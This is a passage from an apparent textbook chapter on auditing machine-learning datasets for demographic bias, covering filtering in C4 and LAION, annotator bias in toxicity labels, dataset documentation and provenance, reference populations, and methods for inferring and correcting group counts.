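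A model trained on tweets and US census data estimated the dialect of each page. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These rates are rough, because *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that researchers dispute whether dialect can be reliably recognized from written text.

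African American English is rare in C4 mainly because of what people publish on the web or because of C4's other filters, one of which kept a page only if a language detector rated it at least 99% likely to be English. The word list had a smaller effect. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the final pages, and if the list removed 42% of the pages in the dialect, they were only about 0.11% of the collection before that step. Dropping the list would help, but the dialect would still be almost absent.

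Hong and colleagues audited the kind of CLIP filter that LAION used. They applied it to a 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool, the raw material for the DataComp benchmark, and kept the top 30% of pairs. CommonPool does not record anyone's gender, so they ran commercial face-analysis software on 100,000 of the images and studied about 11,000 that showed a single face. There were 42.1% more images labelled male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterward. The filter removed more older women than older men, but more boys than girls.

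Captions containing words for LGBTQ people also passed the filter less often. English captions passed 48% of the time, so by these figures English rose from about 36% of the raw captions to about 57% of the filtered ones. CLIP had learned mainly from English text, which probably explains much of this increase.

Hong and colleagues call the general pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups already scarce in the raw data lose the most. Their results for gender and language fit this pattern, but their results for race do not. Images that CLIP grouped with white faces made up two-thirds of the total, yet they passed the filter less often than images grouped with Black faces. The audit relied on inferred gender and race, and Hong and colleagues accept that some groups may appear on websites with better alt-text. Filtering changes the dataset whatever the cause, but if the cause is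 poor captions, replacing CLIP would not fix them.

A filter for beauty is harder to defend on technical grounds. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor estimates, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much people would like an image. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, trained its earliest versions on images selected by the predictor. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (January 2026) audited the predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, comparing images that scored above and below 6.5, a common cutoff for high quality. They used three collections: about 1.2 billion LAION images that had scored at least 4.5, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt.

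For the LAION images they measured whether a word appeared in the captions of high-scoring images more often than chance would predict:

PMI = log [*P*(word and high score) / (*P*(word) × *P*(high score))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when there is no association. Words for women had the highest PMI of any identity term and appeared in the captions of 15,706 high-scoring images. Words for men and for LGBTQ people appeared less often than expected. "Gay" appeared in 102 captions, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. Taylor and colleagues interpret the result for women as a "male gaze", in which women appear as something to look at, though a simple count would have made it look like good representation.

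Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. None came from its African, Oceanian, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian collections, while 35 came from European paintings and 60 from Asian art, all Japanese prints. Taylor and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence of an imperial taste. But part of the gap must come from the type of object, since the 30,011 Greek and Roman items also produced no high scores. The predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures. On WikiArt, it gave high scores to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, and to one of 762 by Picasso.

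The predictor's training data help explain which images it scores highly. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site. Most of the rest were AI-generated images rated by volunteers, 50 of whom supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Another 18 people rated a small third set. LAION's founder chose how to combine the three sets based on what looked best to him. It is unclear how much today's image generators depend on this work, because their developers now disclose little about training data.

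### Labelling: the question, the annotators and the vote

A label depends on the question annotators answer. ImageNet's workers mostly had to say whether a given object was visible in an image, and ImageNet allows only one label per image. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *Data and its (dis)contents* that some photographs are therefore labelled with something in the background. When researchers later rebuilt ImageNet's test set, the new version differed from the old largely because of how they combined the workers' answers. Requiring more workers to agree produced a very different dataset.

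The best evidence on how labelling creates bias concerns toxic language. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 labelled tweets. Tweets that appeared to be in African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). A model trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% in White-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled so many of those tweets offensive. As with the hiring data, measuring accuracy against the annotators' labels would miss any mistake that the annotators and the model shared.

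The finding also holds without guessing dialect from text: on tweets by people who had stated their own race, the model was 1.5 times as likely to label those by African Americans offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of dialect bias with all five Twitter datasets it tested. Other groups face similar problems. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study in which a popular toxicity-scoring service rated many American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

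Sap and colleagues then tested whether better instructions would help. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, annotators said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. That fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1% when they prompted annotators to consider the author's likely race. The wording of the question also mattered, since annotators said that only 26.9% of the tweets offended them personally. The instructions changed the labels but did not clearly make them more accurate. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid appearing prejudiced.

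A team that balances its annotators by race could still get skewed labels, because annotators' beliefs may matter more. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and then surveyed their beliefs. Black and white annotators differed little on anti-Black posts, with average offensiveness ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Beliefs mattered more. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and more conservative annotators tended to rate African American English as more toxic.

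Majority voting then hides the disagreement. Suppose 80% of a pool would call a certain kind of joke offensive, while the 20% who grew up with it would not. If a team picks five annotators at random for each joke, at least three will say "offensive" about 94% of the time, so only about 6% of the final labels will reflect the view of one-fifth of the pool. Averaging has a similar effect. Taylor and colleagues point out that voters in the photography contest disagreed most about unconventional pictures, and the predictor's training reduced all those votes to a single number.

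Teams now also use AI models as annotators. Girrbach and colleagues had three models that handle both images and text label the perceived race or ethnicity of people in LAION-400M, kept only the cases where all three agreed, and trained a classifier on those. They then compared it with two human annotators on 648 images using Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

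The classifier's agreement with the human annotators averaged 0.638, almost as high as the annotators' agreement with each other, which was 0.654. The classifier could also label images at a scale that no team of annotators could match. But the annotators, like the classifier, judged race by appearance, and they didn't know how the people in the photographs identified themselves. Requiring three models to agree also filters the data, because it removes ambiguous faces before training.

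### Does a larger dataset dilute bias?

Schuhmann and colleagues argued for large datasets on the grounds that models trained on more data generally perform better and handle new tasks better. A large dataset can also help a group whose main problem is too few examples. African American English makes up only 0.07% of C4, but that is still about 255,000 pages, far more than a small, carefully balanced collection could include.

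However, more data of the same kind will not correct a skewed pattern, just as more résumés did not help the hiring model. Paullada and colleagues therefore reject the idea that very large datasets are free of the biases found in smaller ones.

Some evidence suggests that bias has worsened as datasets have grown. Girrbach and colleagues cite two studies that compared LAION-400M with a later LAION set of two billion pairs. Both found more bias with the larger set, including, in one study, the labelling of Black and Latino men as "criminal". But the two sets were also filtered differently. Hong and colleagues report that LAION lowered the CLIP cutoff from 0.3 to 0.28 for the English part of its later collection, which let in pairs that the earlier filter would have rejected. A fairer test would draw 400 million pairs at random from the larger set and compare models trained on that sample with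 models trained on LAION-400M. If the extra bias remained, it would be due to the larger set's content rather than its size.

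## Setting the scope: intended use, records and reference population

Whether a dataset's counts are acceptable depends on its intended use, as with the Pittsburgh driving data, so the auditor settles the scope of the audit before computing anything.

### Turning an intended use into a question

Suppose an engineering company wants to train a model to screen applicants for engineering jobs, using 1,000 old CVs that its recruiters rated "suitable" or "unsuitable". The auditor first records this intended use, then the people it affects (mainly the applicants), and then the harms to test for. The model might reject qualified women, which would be an allocative harm. If the data include recruiters' written comments, they might demean some applicants, which would be a representational harm.

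An audit question should specify the groups, the comparison and the result that would count as a problem. For example, an auditor could ask, "Among CVs with the same degree and similar experience, did recruiters rate women suitable at least 5 percentage points less often than men?" The auditor can answer this from the CVs and ratings if the applicants' gender is known. No count can answer "Is this dataset biased against women?" because that question doesn't specify what standard to apply or whether the suspected fault is in the choice of CVs or in the ratings. The more specific question still relies on the assumption that degrees and experience are a fair measure of who is qualified, so the auditor should record that assumption too.

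Some harms can't be tested by examining the data. For example, recruiters may trust the model's output too much, but the old CVs can't show whether they will. The auditor should list such harms as untested so that nobody assumes the audit ruled them out.

The audit plan has to state the 5-point threshold from the start. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a 4-point gap can pass the dataset by setting the limit at 5 or fail it by setting it at 3. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that an auditor checking whether an AI system keeps working as conditions change must specify the claim, its scope and the criterion for accepting it before judging the evidence. They drew 43 requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and 81.2% of the ratings were favorable. However, nobody has yet tested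 whether following them improves real audits.

### What datasheets, data statements and data cards record

The next step is to find out where the data came from. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard record for this in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about its motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators are supposed to read the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues did not intend the questions as a checklist.

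*A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints the questions. Several are especially useful to an auditor: whether the dataset is a sample, what larger set it came from, and how the creators verified that it represents that set.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a more specialized record for text and speech. A data statement explains why the creators chose the texts, which variety of the language they contain, who the speakers and annotators were, and in what situation people spoke or wrote. This would help an auditor of toxic-language data, but annotators' demographics do not show their beliefs, which mattered more than race in Sap and colleagues' survey.

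Data cards are structured summaries that, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), focus on provenance, collection, representativeness and ethical considerations. *Data Cards* (2022), which introduced them, emphasizes facts that nobody could discover by examining the data. For example, nobody could tell from the 1,000 CVs whether the company had already deleted the CVs of everyone it rejected at a first screening.

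Often these records do not exist. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined records generated for models shared on Hugging Face and found that only 39.35% contained any information about datasets. The share was 64.93% for models that cited a paper and 35.35% for the rest. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that data cards tended to be less complete for datasets with crowdsourced labels (a rank correlation of −0.384), even though auditors particularly need to know who assigned such labels and how.

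Outsiders can rarely fill these gaps from their own knowledge. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) includes a version for experts to complete on other people's datasets, which drops all the questions about cleaning and labelling because the experts would most likely not know the answers.

### Tracing provenance when records are missing

An auditor can still work backward from the published dataset to its sources. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, did this for 44 collections of text used to fine-tune language models, which together contained 1,858 datasets. They were mainly interested in licences, and for each dataset they:

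1. gathered every licence reported on GitHub, Hugging Face, the research index Papers with Code and in the accompanying paper;
2. looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data, as opposed to the code published with it;
3. identified the type of licence, or marked it "unspecified" if they found none;
4. classified what it allowed, using the strictest terms where there were several licences.

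They also recorded the creators and the original sources of the text. The three websites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets, and the manual search reduced this to about 30%. For 16% to 29% of the datasets, the websites listed terms that were too permissive, often because someone had mistaken the code's licence for the data's.

The search for a dataset's licence can also recover its sources, which, unlike the licence, help show which people are in the dataset. Mahari and colleagues found that the original sources were often lost after several rounds of repackaging, so volunteers scanned about 500 papers to identify them. Even then, 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that the dataset creators had not disclosed. An auditor should report such sources as unknown and not assume that they resemble the known ones.

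*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh et al., 2024) extended the work to 3,916 datasets and also checked the terms of the original sources. By volume, only 21% of the text had a non-commercial dataset licence, but 99.8% had a non-commercial restriction on at least one of its sources. The figures were 26% and 78% for speech, and 33% and 99% for video. Someone who checked only the finished dataset's licence would have missed most of the restrictions.

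The tracing also showed that organizations in Africa and South America had created less than 0.2% of the content in each medium. This figure is based on who assembled the data, so it doesn't measure who appears in them. The number of languages had grown to more than 600, but the distribution across languages and places had not become significantly more even since 2013.

For a recommender system, the auditor would also need a record of what the system showed its users.

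### What 16 evaluation resources document

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) audited the public documentation available in April 2026 for 11 text benchmarks and five image-text collections. It distinguishes source users, who contributed the content and judgments, from target users, whose needs the results are meant to reflect. For a medical benchmark built from exam questions, the target users might be clinicians in many kinds of hospital, and knowing who wrote the exam is not enough to tell whether the scores apply to all of them.

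Two doctoral students, one of them an author of the study, scored each resource on six criteria. A score of 0 meant the information was absent and 1 meant the documentation mentioned it. A score of 2 required something a reader could inspect, such as a metadata field or a scoring rule.

| What the documentation should cover | Mean score | Resources scoring 1 or 2 | Resources scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
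| Who produced the content | 2.00 | 16 | 16 |
| Which users or settings the results are for | 1.00 | 16 | 0 |
| Who the annotators were | 0.56 | 9 | 0 |
| Spelling, date and unit conventions | 0.31 | 4 | 1 |
| How scoring treats valid alternative answers | 1.44 | 12 | 11 |
| Web addresses, language tags or country fields | 0.69 | 6 | 5 |

The students agreed on 95 of the 96 scores (99.0%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.984. They differed only over whether one collection's published image links were enough to trace its sources, and settled on a 2. This agreement shows that people who have discussed the rubric beforehand can apply it consistently, but not that its standards are set at the right level. An inspectable record is easier to picture for the origin of content than for intended users, so the zero in the second row partly reflects a demanding definition. Still, an auditor can expect to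 find out where a benchmark came from, but to have to work out the use population independently.

A well-documented dataset can still be flawed. All 11 text benchmarks received a 2 for documenting how they score answers, including DROP, a test of reading comprehension. Nayeem and Rafiei then took answers that DROP's official exact-match scoring accepted and changed only the spelling, date format or time format. The share accepted fell from 100% to 33.3%. The size of the decrease is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 92 percentage points, but DROP's well-documented rule clearly rejects some correct answers.

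Formal standards don't close this gap either. In July 2026, NIST published a draft template for documenting datasets in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). Of the template's seven main fields, only the one identifying the dataset is required. Composition and provenance are recommended, while intended use and evidence of quality are optional. A document could therefore conform to the basic template and still give an auditor little useful information. NIST kept the template loose to suit every kind of organization, and also supplies a more detailed profile that organizations can adopt or replace.

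### Choosing the reference population

Suppose 200 of the engineering company's 1,000 CVs are from women. The table compares this 20% share with three possible references, using invented figures for the workforce and the applicants.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Women expected in 1,000 CVs | Verdict on 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 500 | Far too few |
| Current engineering workforce | 15% | 150 | More than expected |
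| Recent applicants | 21% | 210 | About right |

The last verdict allows for chance, since a random sample of 1,000 applicants would usually include between 185 and 235 women.

An equal split between men and women is most useful for a test set. If the model is wrong about 10% of the time for both groups, a test set of 800 men and 200 women gives the men's error rate to within about 2 percentage points and the women's to within about 4. Equal numbers would make the two estimates equally precise. Equal numbers in the training set would also stop the model from learning mostly from men. But overall accuracy on an equal test set would not predict the model's overall accuracy among applicants, most of whom are men.

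The current workforce is easy to look up in official statistics, and it would be the right reference for a system meant for engineers who already have jobs. It is a poor reference for hiring because it reflects whatever discrimination kept women out in the past, as with the aerospace engineers in Danks and London's example. A dataset with very few women would therefore pass the audit.

Recent applicants are the best main reference because they are the closest available match to the use population. However, the company's reputation or the wording of its advertisements may have discouraged women from applying. The auditor can check for this by also comparing the CVs with recent engineering graduates. Whichever reference the auditor picks, a good match does not show whether the recruiters rated the women fairly.

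Calling a dataset "representative" can leave its reference population unclear. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the word may mean a proportional match to a target population or merely data from which a model can learn general patterns. It may also describe a subset that resembles the larger dataset it came from. For example, a random tenth of LAION-400M is representative of the full dataset but not necessarily of any country's population.

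Sometimes no usable reference exists. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that no one can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Some questions don't need a representative sample, though. According to *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022), a small set that covers only part of a population can be enough to reject a hypothesis, but not to draw conclusions about the whole population. For example, a few dozen voices from one region could refute a claim that speech software works equally well everywhere.

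### Choosing the groups and who takes part

The choice of groups determines which differences an auditor can see. Suppose that 600 of the CVs are for junior posts, including 180 from women, and 400 are for senior posts, including 20 from women. Women's overall share is still 20%, which looks about right compared with the applicants. But their share is 30% for junior posts and 5% for senior ones, so a model that screens senior candidates would have only 20 CVs from women to learn from.

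Testing every possible combination would produce too many false alarms. Five age bands, three gender categories, six ethnic groups and ten topics make 900 combinations. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 45 combinations would look like problems even if none were.

In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues offer a way to narrow the list for large collections of text or images. The auditor asks who is in the data, what content is in the data, and how the two are associated. The auditor starts with general questions, such as whether the data depict people at all and how much of the content is sensitive, and then asks how often particular groups appear alongside sensitive content. Díaz and colleagues suggest starting with age, gender, and race or ethnicity. For each analysis, the auditor notes the effort it will take, any word lists or classifiers it depends on, and whether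 it measures the data directly or relies on a classifier's predictions.

They provide no fixed list of identities because the signs of identity vary with place and time. Hispanic surnames, for example, are common in both Latin America and the Philippines, so surnames alone cannot measure cultural diversity. They also say that the acceptable size of a gap depends on context, so there is no standard threshold and an auditor must justify one for each audit.

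An audit that covers only what is easy to count can seem more complete than it is. When Díaz and colleagues applied their framework to C4, they found about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. They could not count nonbinary pronouns because they had no reliable way to separate singular "they" from plural "they", so they reported the count as unknown and warned against using the results to make decisions about nonbinary people. If they had published only the two numbers, readers might have assumed that the audit covered gender completely. Choosing the easiest analyses first has a similar effect, since the available tools work best for English and Western data.

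People affected by a system may know of harms that the auditor has not thought to measure. Rezk and colleagues define participatory auditing as auditing in which those people set the standards for judging the system. Ciston, in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, likewise advises teams to ask the people affected by a dataset what careful practice would mean to them, and to pause or even stop a project if necessary. For the CVs, the auditor could talk to rejected female applicants and might learn that recruiters marked them down for career breaks, which the audit would then also examine.

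The results depend on who is invited. Rezk and colleagues recruited through posters and mailing lists on a university campus and paid each participant £40. Although they selected people to balance age and background, 17 of the 21 were under 35, and such a group might overlook problems that affect older users. Participants repeatedly asked to see the document collection behind the search results, which a dataset auditor can often provide. They were less critical when the system looked competent, so it would be sensible to ask future participants what harms they expect before showing them any results.

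## Counting who is in the data

When every record has a group label, the auditor counts the records in each group, divides by the total and compares the shares with the reference population. Blank fields complicate the comparison. Suppose 200 of the engineering company's 1,000 CVs give the applicant's gender as female, 600 give it as male and 200 leave it blank. Women make up 25% of the applicants who answered, but their share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. An auditor who reports only the 25% figure is assuming that women and men were equally likely to skip the question.

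Most collections of images and text have no group labels. Text may contain direct signs of identity, such as pronouns, but Díaz and colleagues point out that an auditor often needs a classifier to guess the age or gender of people in images. The auditor should also say whether a percentage refers to people or images, since a photograph of ten men and one woman counts as eleven people but one image.

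### Self-report and linked records

Asking people is the best way to learn how they identify. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* agrees but infers gender and origin from names, because surveying everyone in its data was not feasible. Sometimes the law restricts asking. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders from collecting demographic data, to prevent deliberate discrimination, and that France does not collect racial statistics. People may also distrust the institution that asks. Making the question optional respects their privacy, but those who answer may differ from those who don't.

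An auditor can sometimes join the dataset to another file in which people identified themselves. Dong and Wang oppose predicting gender where this or another such alternative is reasonably available. But privacy rules often limit such sharing, and official records are not always self-reported. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study covering 24 US states and Puerto Rico in which existing datasets misclassified over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. Some of those datasets had filled in race by algorithm. In Scotland, poor ethnicity data in health records hid a 68% higher risk of COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers. The auditor needs to know who entered a linked label before trusting it.

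### Inferring race and gender from names

The standard American method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with the makeup of the area where a person lives:

chance of each race ∝ share of that race among people with the surname × chance that someone of that race lives in the area

Suppose that 60% of people with a surname are white and 40% are Black, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain neighborhood. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black, so a resident with that surname has a 1.2 / 1.8, or 67%, chance of being Black.

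Names are often poor evidence of race or gender. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) notes that Black and white American parents choose many of the same names, and that many Chinese names no longer indicate gender when written in the Latin alphabet. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, cite a survey of 19,924 scholars in which the best tool for inferring gender from names misclassified 43% of Chinese women. Every tool in the survey misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents.

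Pipal and colleagues tested tools that infer race on 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where voters state their own race when they register. They drew the sample so that 25% were Black.

| Method | Estimated Black share |
|---|---|
| Surname only, most likely race | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, from the full name | 9.7% |
| Surname and small-area location, most likely race | 22.7% |
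| Neural network trained on voter files, most likely race | 22.2% |
| The same network, adding up its probabilities | 24.7% |

The last two rows come from the same predictions. If ten people each have a 30% chance of being Black, a tool that assigns everyone their most likely race may count none of them as Black. Adding the probabilities gives three. Adding works only if the probabilities are accurate for the people being counted: for the surname-only tool, it gave about 15%.

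Discarding uncertain predictions can make a count worse. According to Pipal and colleagues, *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* found that BISG with a confidence cutoff undercounts Black people by about 19% and overcounts white people by 16%. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that cutoffs for gender predictions disproportionately exclude people from Asian countries.

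Haiku's result has a similar cause. It labelled only half the voters and was right about 89.3% of them. The neural network was right about 90.0% of those same voters, and its lower overall accuracy of 78.5% includes the voters Haiku left unlabelled. Haiku gave no usable label for 75% of Black voters, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. An auditor should report how many people in each group a tool leaves unlabelled, as well as its accuracy on the rest.

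### Objections to inferring identity, and the replies

Dong and Wang set out the case against predicting gender. A wrong prediction misgenders someone, which is a harm in itself. Even a correct one treats gender as something an outsider can read from a face or a name, when people themselves have the authority to say what it is. Prediction also reinforces the norms it relies on, such as the idea that people with long hair are women, and a system with two categories erases everyone outside them. They quote the scholar Keyes, who calls a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms".

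Dong and Wang accept these objections and call all gender prediction illegitimate, but they argue that researchers can still use predictions to validly measure discrimination against women if they use them only to describe groups. A recruiter who reads a CV reacts to the gender that the name suggests, so perceived gender is the relevant measure even if the applicant identifies differently. To apply this, the engineering company would ask recruiters what gender they perceive from a CV and train the tool on their answers.

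This defense is limited because a two-category tool that can help show that women are scarce in a dataset still cannot show that nonbinary people are missing. Dong and Wang therefore want researchers to develop other methods for studying discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people. They would allow prediction only where it brings a benefit that no other reasonable means can achieve.

Refusing to predict race also has drawbacks. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used inferred race to detect disparities in car loans. Opponents of the bureau's regulation attacked the statistics. Dong and Wang warn that calling every such estimate invalid would help people who want to weaken anti-discrimination law.

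Girrbach and colleagues face similar objections to labelling race in photographs. They concede that their categories mix skin color, geography and ethnicity, and that later researchers may treat the labels as facts. They reply that models already pick up racial stereotypes from images, and that nobody can trace those stereotypes to the data without labelling what viewers perceive. They release the race and gender labels only on request and forbid their use for surveillance or profiling. These conditions reduce the risk of misuse, but they depend on users following them.

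### How Girrbach and colleagues labelled LAION-400M

Before this work, published in 2025, researchers had labelled only parts of LAION-400M or relied on its captions. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in every image they could still retrieve:

1. **Detection.** A program called YOLO11 drew a box around each person. The researchers accepted boxes with a confidence as low as 0.25, since they could remove false detections later but could not recover people the program had missed. A human checked 200 images and found 82.5% correct. Another 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% missed someone.
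2. **Size filter.** They dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels. In a test on shrunken photographs, agreement between software and humans on gender became unreliable below that size. This left 199,931,986 people in about 107.5 million images.
3. **Three-model consensus.** Three models that handle images and text labelled 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. For race or ethnicity, the researchers used captions containing country names and related words to find 1 million candidate boxes for each of seven groups. They kept a box only if all three models agreed with each other and with the caption.
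4. **Trained classifiers.** They trained one classifier on 80,000 of the agreed gender labels and another on the race labels, then ran both on all 199.9 million people.
5. **Human validation.** On race or ethnicity, as noted earlier, the classifier agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.638 against 0.654). On gender, the humans and the classifier never confused men with women, but they sometimes disagreed about whether an image was clear enough to judge.

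The classifiers labelled about 42% of the people as men and 35% as women, and the rest as mixed or unclear. They labelled about 28% as White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. They gave more than half no clear race or ethnicity label. If an auditor leaves those people out, the White share rises to at least 56%, so a report should give both figures.

The classifiers scored 97.2% for gender and about 87% for race on their own test sets. Their accuracy on the whole dataset is probably lower, because the test sets contain mainly images on which the labelling models had agreed. In the Latino category, for example, the models agreed with the caption on only 2.7% of candidates, no doubt partly because a caption that mentions Mexico need not describe a Mexican person. Yet 92% of the classifier's Latino labels on the test set were correct, although the human annotators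 often disagreed about who looked Latino. The gender classifier scored 95% and 90% on two outside datasets, and Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower score to errors in that dataset's own labels.

The "unclear" group could also distort the shares. On the test set, the classifier wrongly labeled White people "unclear" more often than other groups, so Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the true White share is higher than 28%. But across the full dataset, images that scored high for "Black" also tended to score high for "unclear", which may mean that the classifier undercounts Black people too. The size filter adds uncertainty as well, because the researchers chose the 30-pixel cutoff by testing gender, not race.

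### The MONET audit

A full count is expensive, and a random sample is often enough. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 103.8 million images, released in May 2026, and an audit of about 5 million of them. Even if only 1 million of the audited images showed people, the sampling error on a share of 50% would be no more than about 0.1 percentage points either way. Labelling errors are a much larger concern.

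Aubin and colleagues used a single model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They instructed it to look for concrete evidence, such as clothing or signs, before choosing a label, and to answer "unknown" when it found too little. Most images contained no people. The rest showed roughly equal numbers of men and women, but far more adults than children or elderly people. Skin tones clustered in the middle of a six-point scale, and European and North American settings dominated.

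The "unknown" option discourages the model from guessing, but it can also hide a group whose members are harder to label, as Haiku's missing answers did. Aubin and colleagues did not check the labels by hand at scale, so nobody knows how often this happened. They recorded the predominant gender of each image, whereas Girrbach and colleagues labelled each person, so their gender shares are not directly comparable. Some of the cultural origins also overlap, such as "Italian" and "European" or "Asian American" and "Asian", so an auditor would have to merge them before comparing the data with any population. Aubin and colleagues say the labels are suitable only for statistics about the dataset as a whole.

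### Correcting a count for classifier error

If auditors know how often a classifier errs, they can correct its counts. Sensitivity is the share of a group's members that the classifier labels as members. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves out. The observed share of the group combines correct labels and false ones:

observed = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

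Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a dataset, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Out of 1,000 people, it correctly labels 90 of the 100 members and wrongly adds 45 of the 900 others. The group appears to be 13.5% of the data. The correction recovers the true figure:

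(0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%

For a small group, the corrected share depends heavily on specificity. If the auditor estimated the specificity of 0.95 by checking 500 people outside the group, the real value could plausibly be from 0.93 to 0.97, which would put the corrected share between about 8% and 12%. The error rates should come from a random, hand-labelled sample of the same dataset. Rates from a test set of easy images, such as those on which several models agreed, would make the correction too small.

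The formula corrects a group's share but not comparisons between groups. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and recruiters rated 40% of the men and 25% of the women suitable. If a tool mislabels 10% of each gender, the apparent rates are 38.5% and 26.5%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12. Pipal and colleagues measured this effect with party registration. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats. When they assigned each voter a single race, every tool understated that gap, by 36% to 65%. BIRDiE, a statistical method that estimates race and party together from BISG probabilities, came within 3 points of the true gap. It assumes that names are unrelated to party among people of the same race and location.

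Missing labels cause a different problem. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Partly for this reason, its labels made white voters appear 10.3 years older than Black voters on average, when the true difference was 4.3. Applying one set of error rates to each race cannot correct this, because the voters without labels differ from others of the same race. Filling in the missing labels with the neural network's almost eliminated the error in age, but the party gap remained badly understated.

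### Counting combined groups

The share of women in the engineering company's CVs looked about right overall, but few of the CVs for senior posts came from women. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) found a similar problem in FairFace, a collection of face photographs whose makers aimed for balance by race, age and gender. FairFace's 86,744 training images are spread unevenly across the 126 combinations of those attributes.

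Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, developed a systematic way to find such gaps, called coverage analysis:

1. Choose the attributes that matter and sort continuous ones, such as age, into bands.
2. Set a minimum number of people for each combination.
3. Count the people who match every combination, including those that leave some attributes open, such as "senior post, female, any age".
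4. Flag the combinations that fall below the minimum, but list only the broadest ones.
5. Ask someone who knows the subject to remove combinations that are impossible or very unlikely, such as teenagers with graduate degrees.

An auditor who requires at least 30 CVs per group would flag the engineering company's 20 women in senior posts. The auditor would not need to list senior women over 50 separately, because that group cannot be larger than the group of all senior women. Asudeh and colleagues found so few widowed Hispanic women in the criminal records collected by ProPublica that a model might predict that all of them would reoffend.

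The list can still become unmanageably long. Asudeh and colleagues construct a dataset of 20 records and 20 yes-or-no attributes that produces 184,776 flagged combinations, even after the narrower ones are removed. The auditor therefore has to limit the analysis to attributes with a plausible link to harm.

Asudeh and colleagues take their minimum of about 30 from a statistical rule of thumb, which suggests 20 to 50 people for each minor subgroup. That is enough to show that a group is not absent, but too few to measure how well a model works for it. If a model errs on 10% of the people in a cell of *n*, the approximate 95% margin is:

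margin = 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / *n*)

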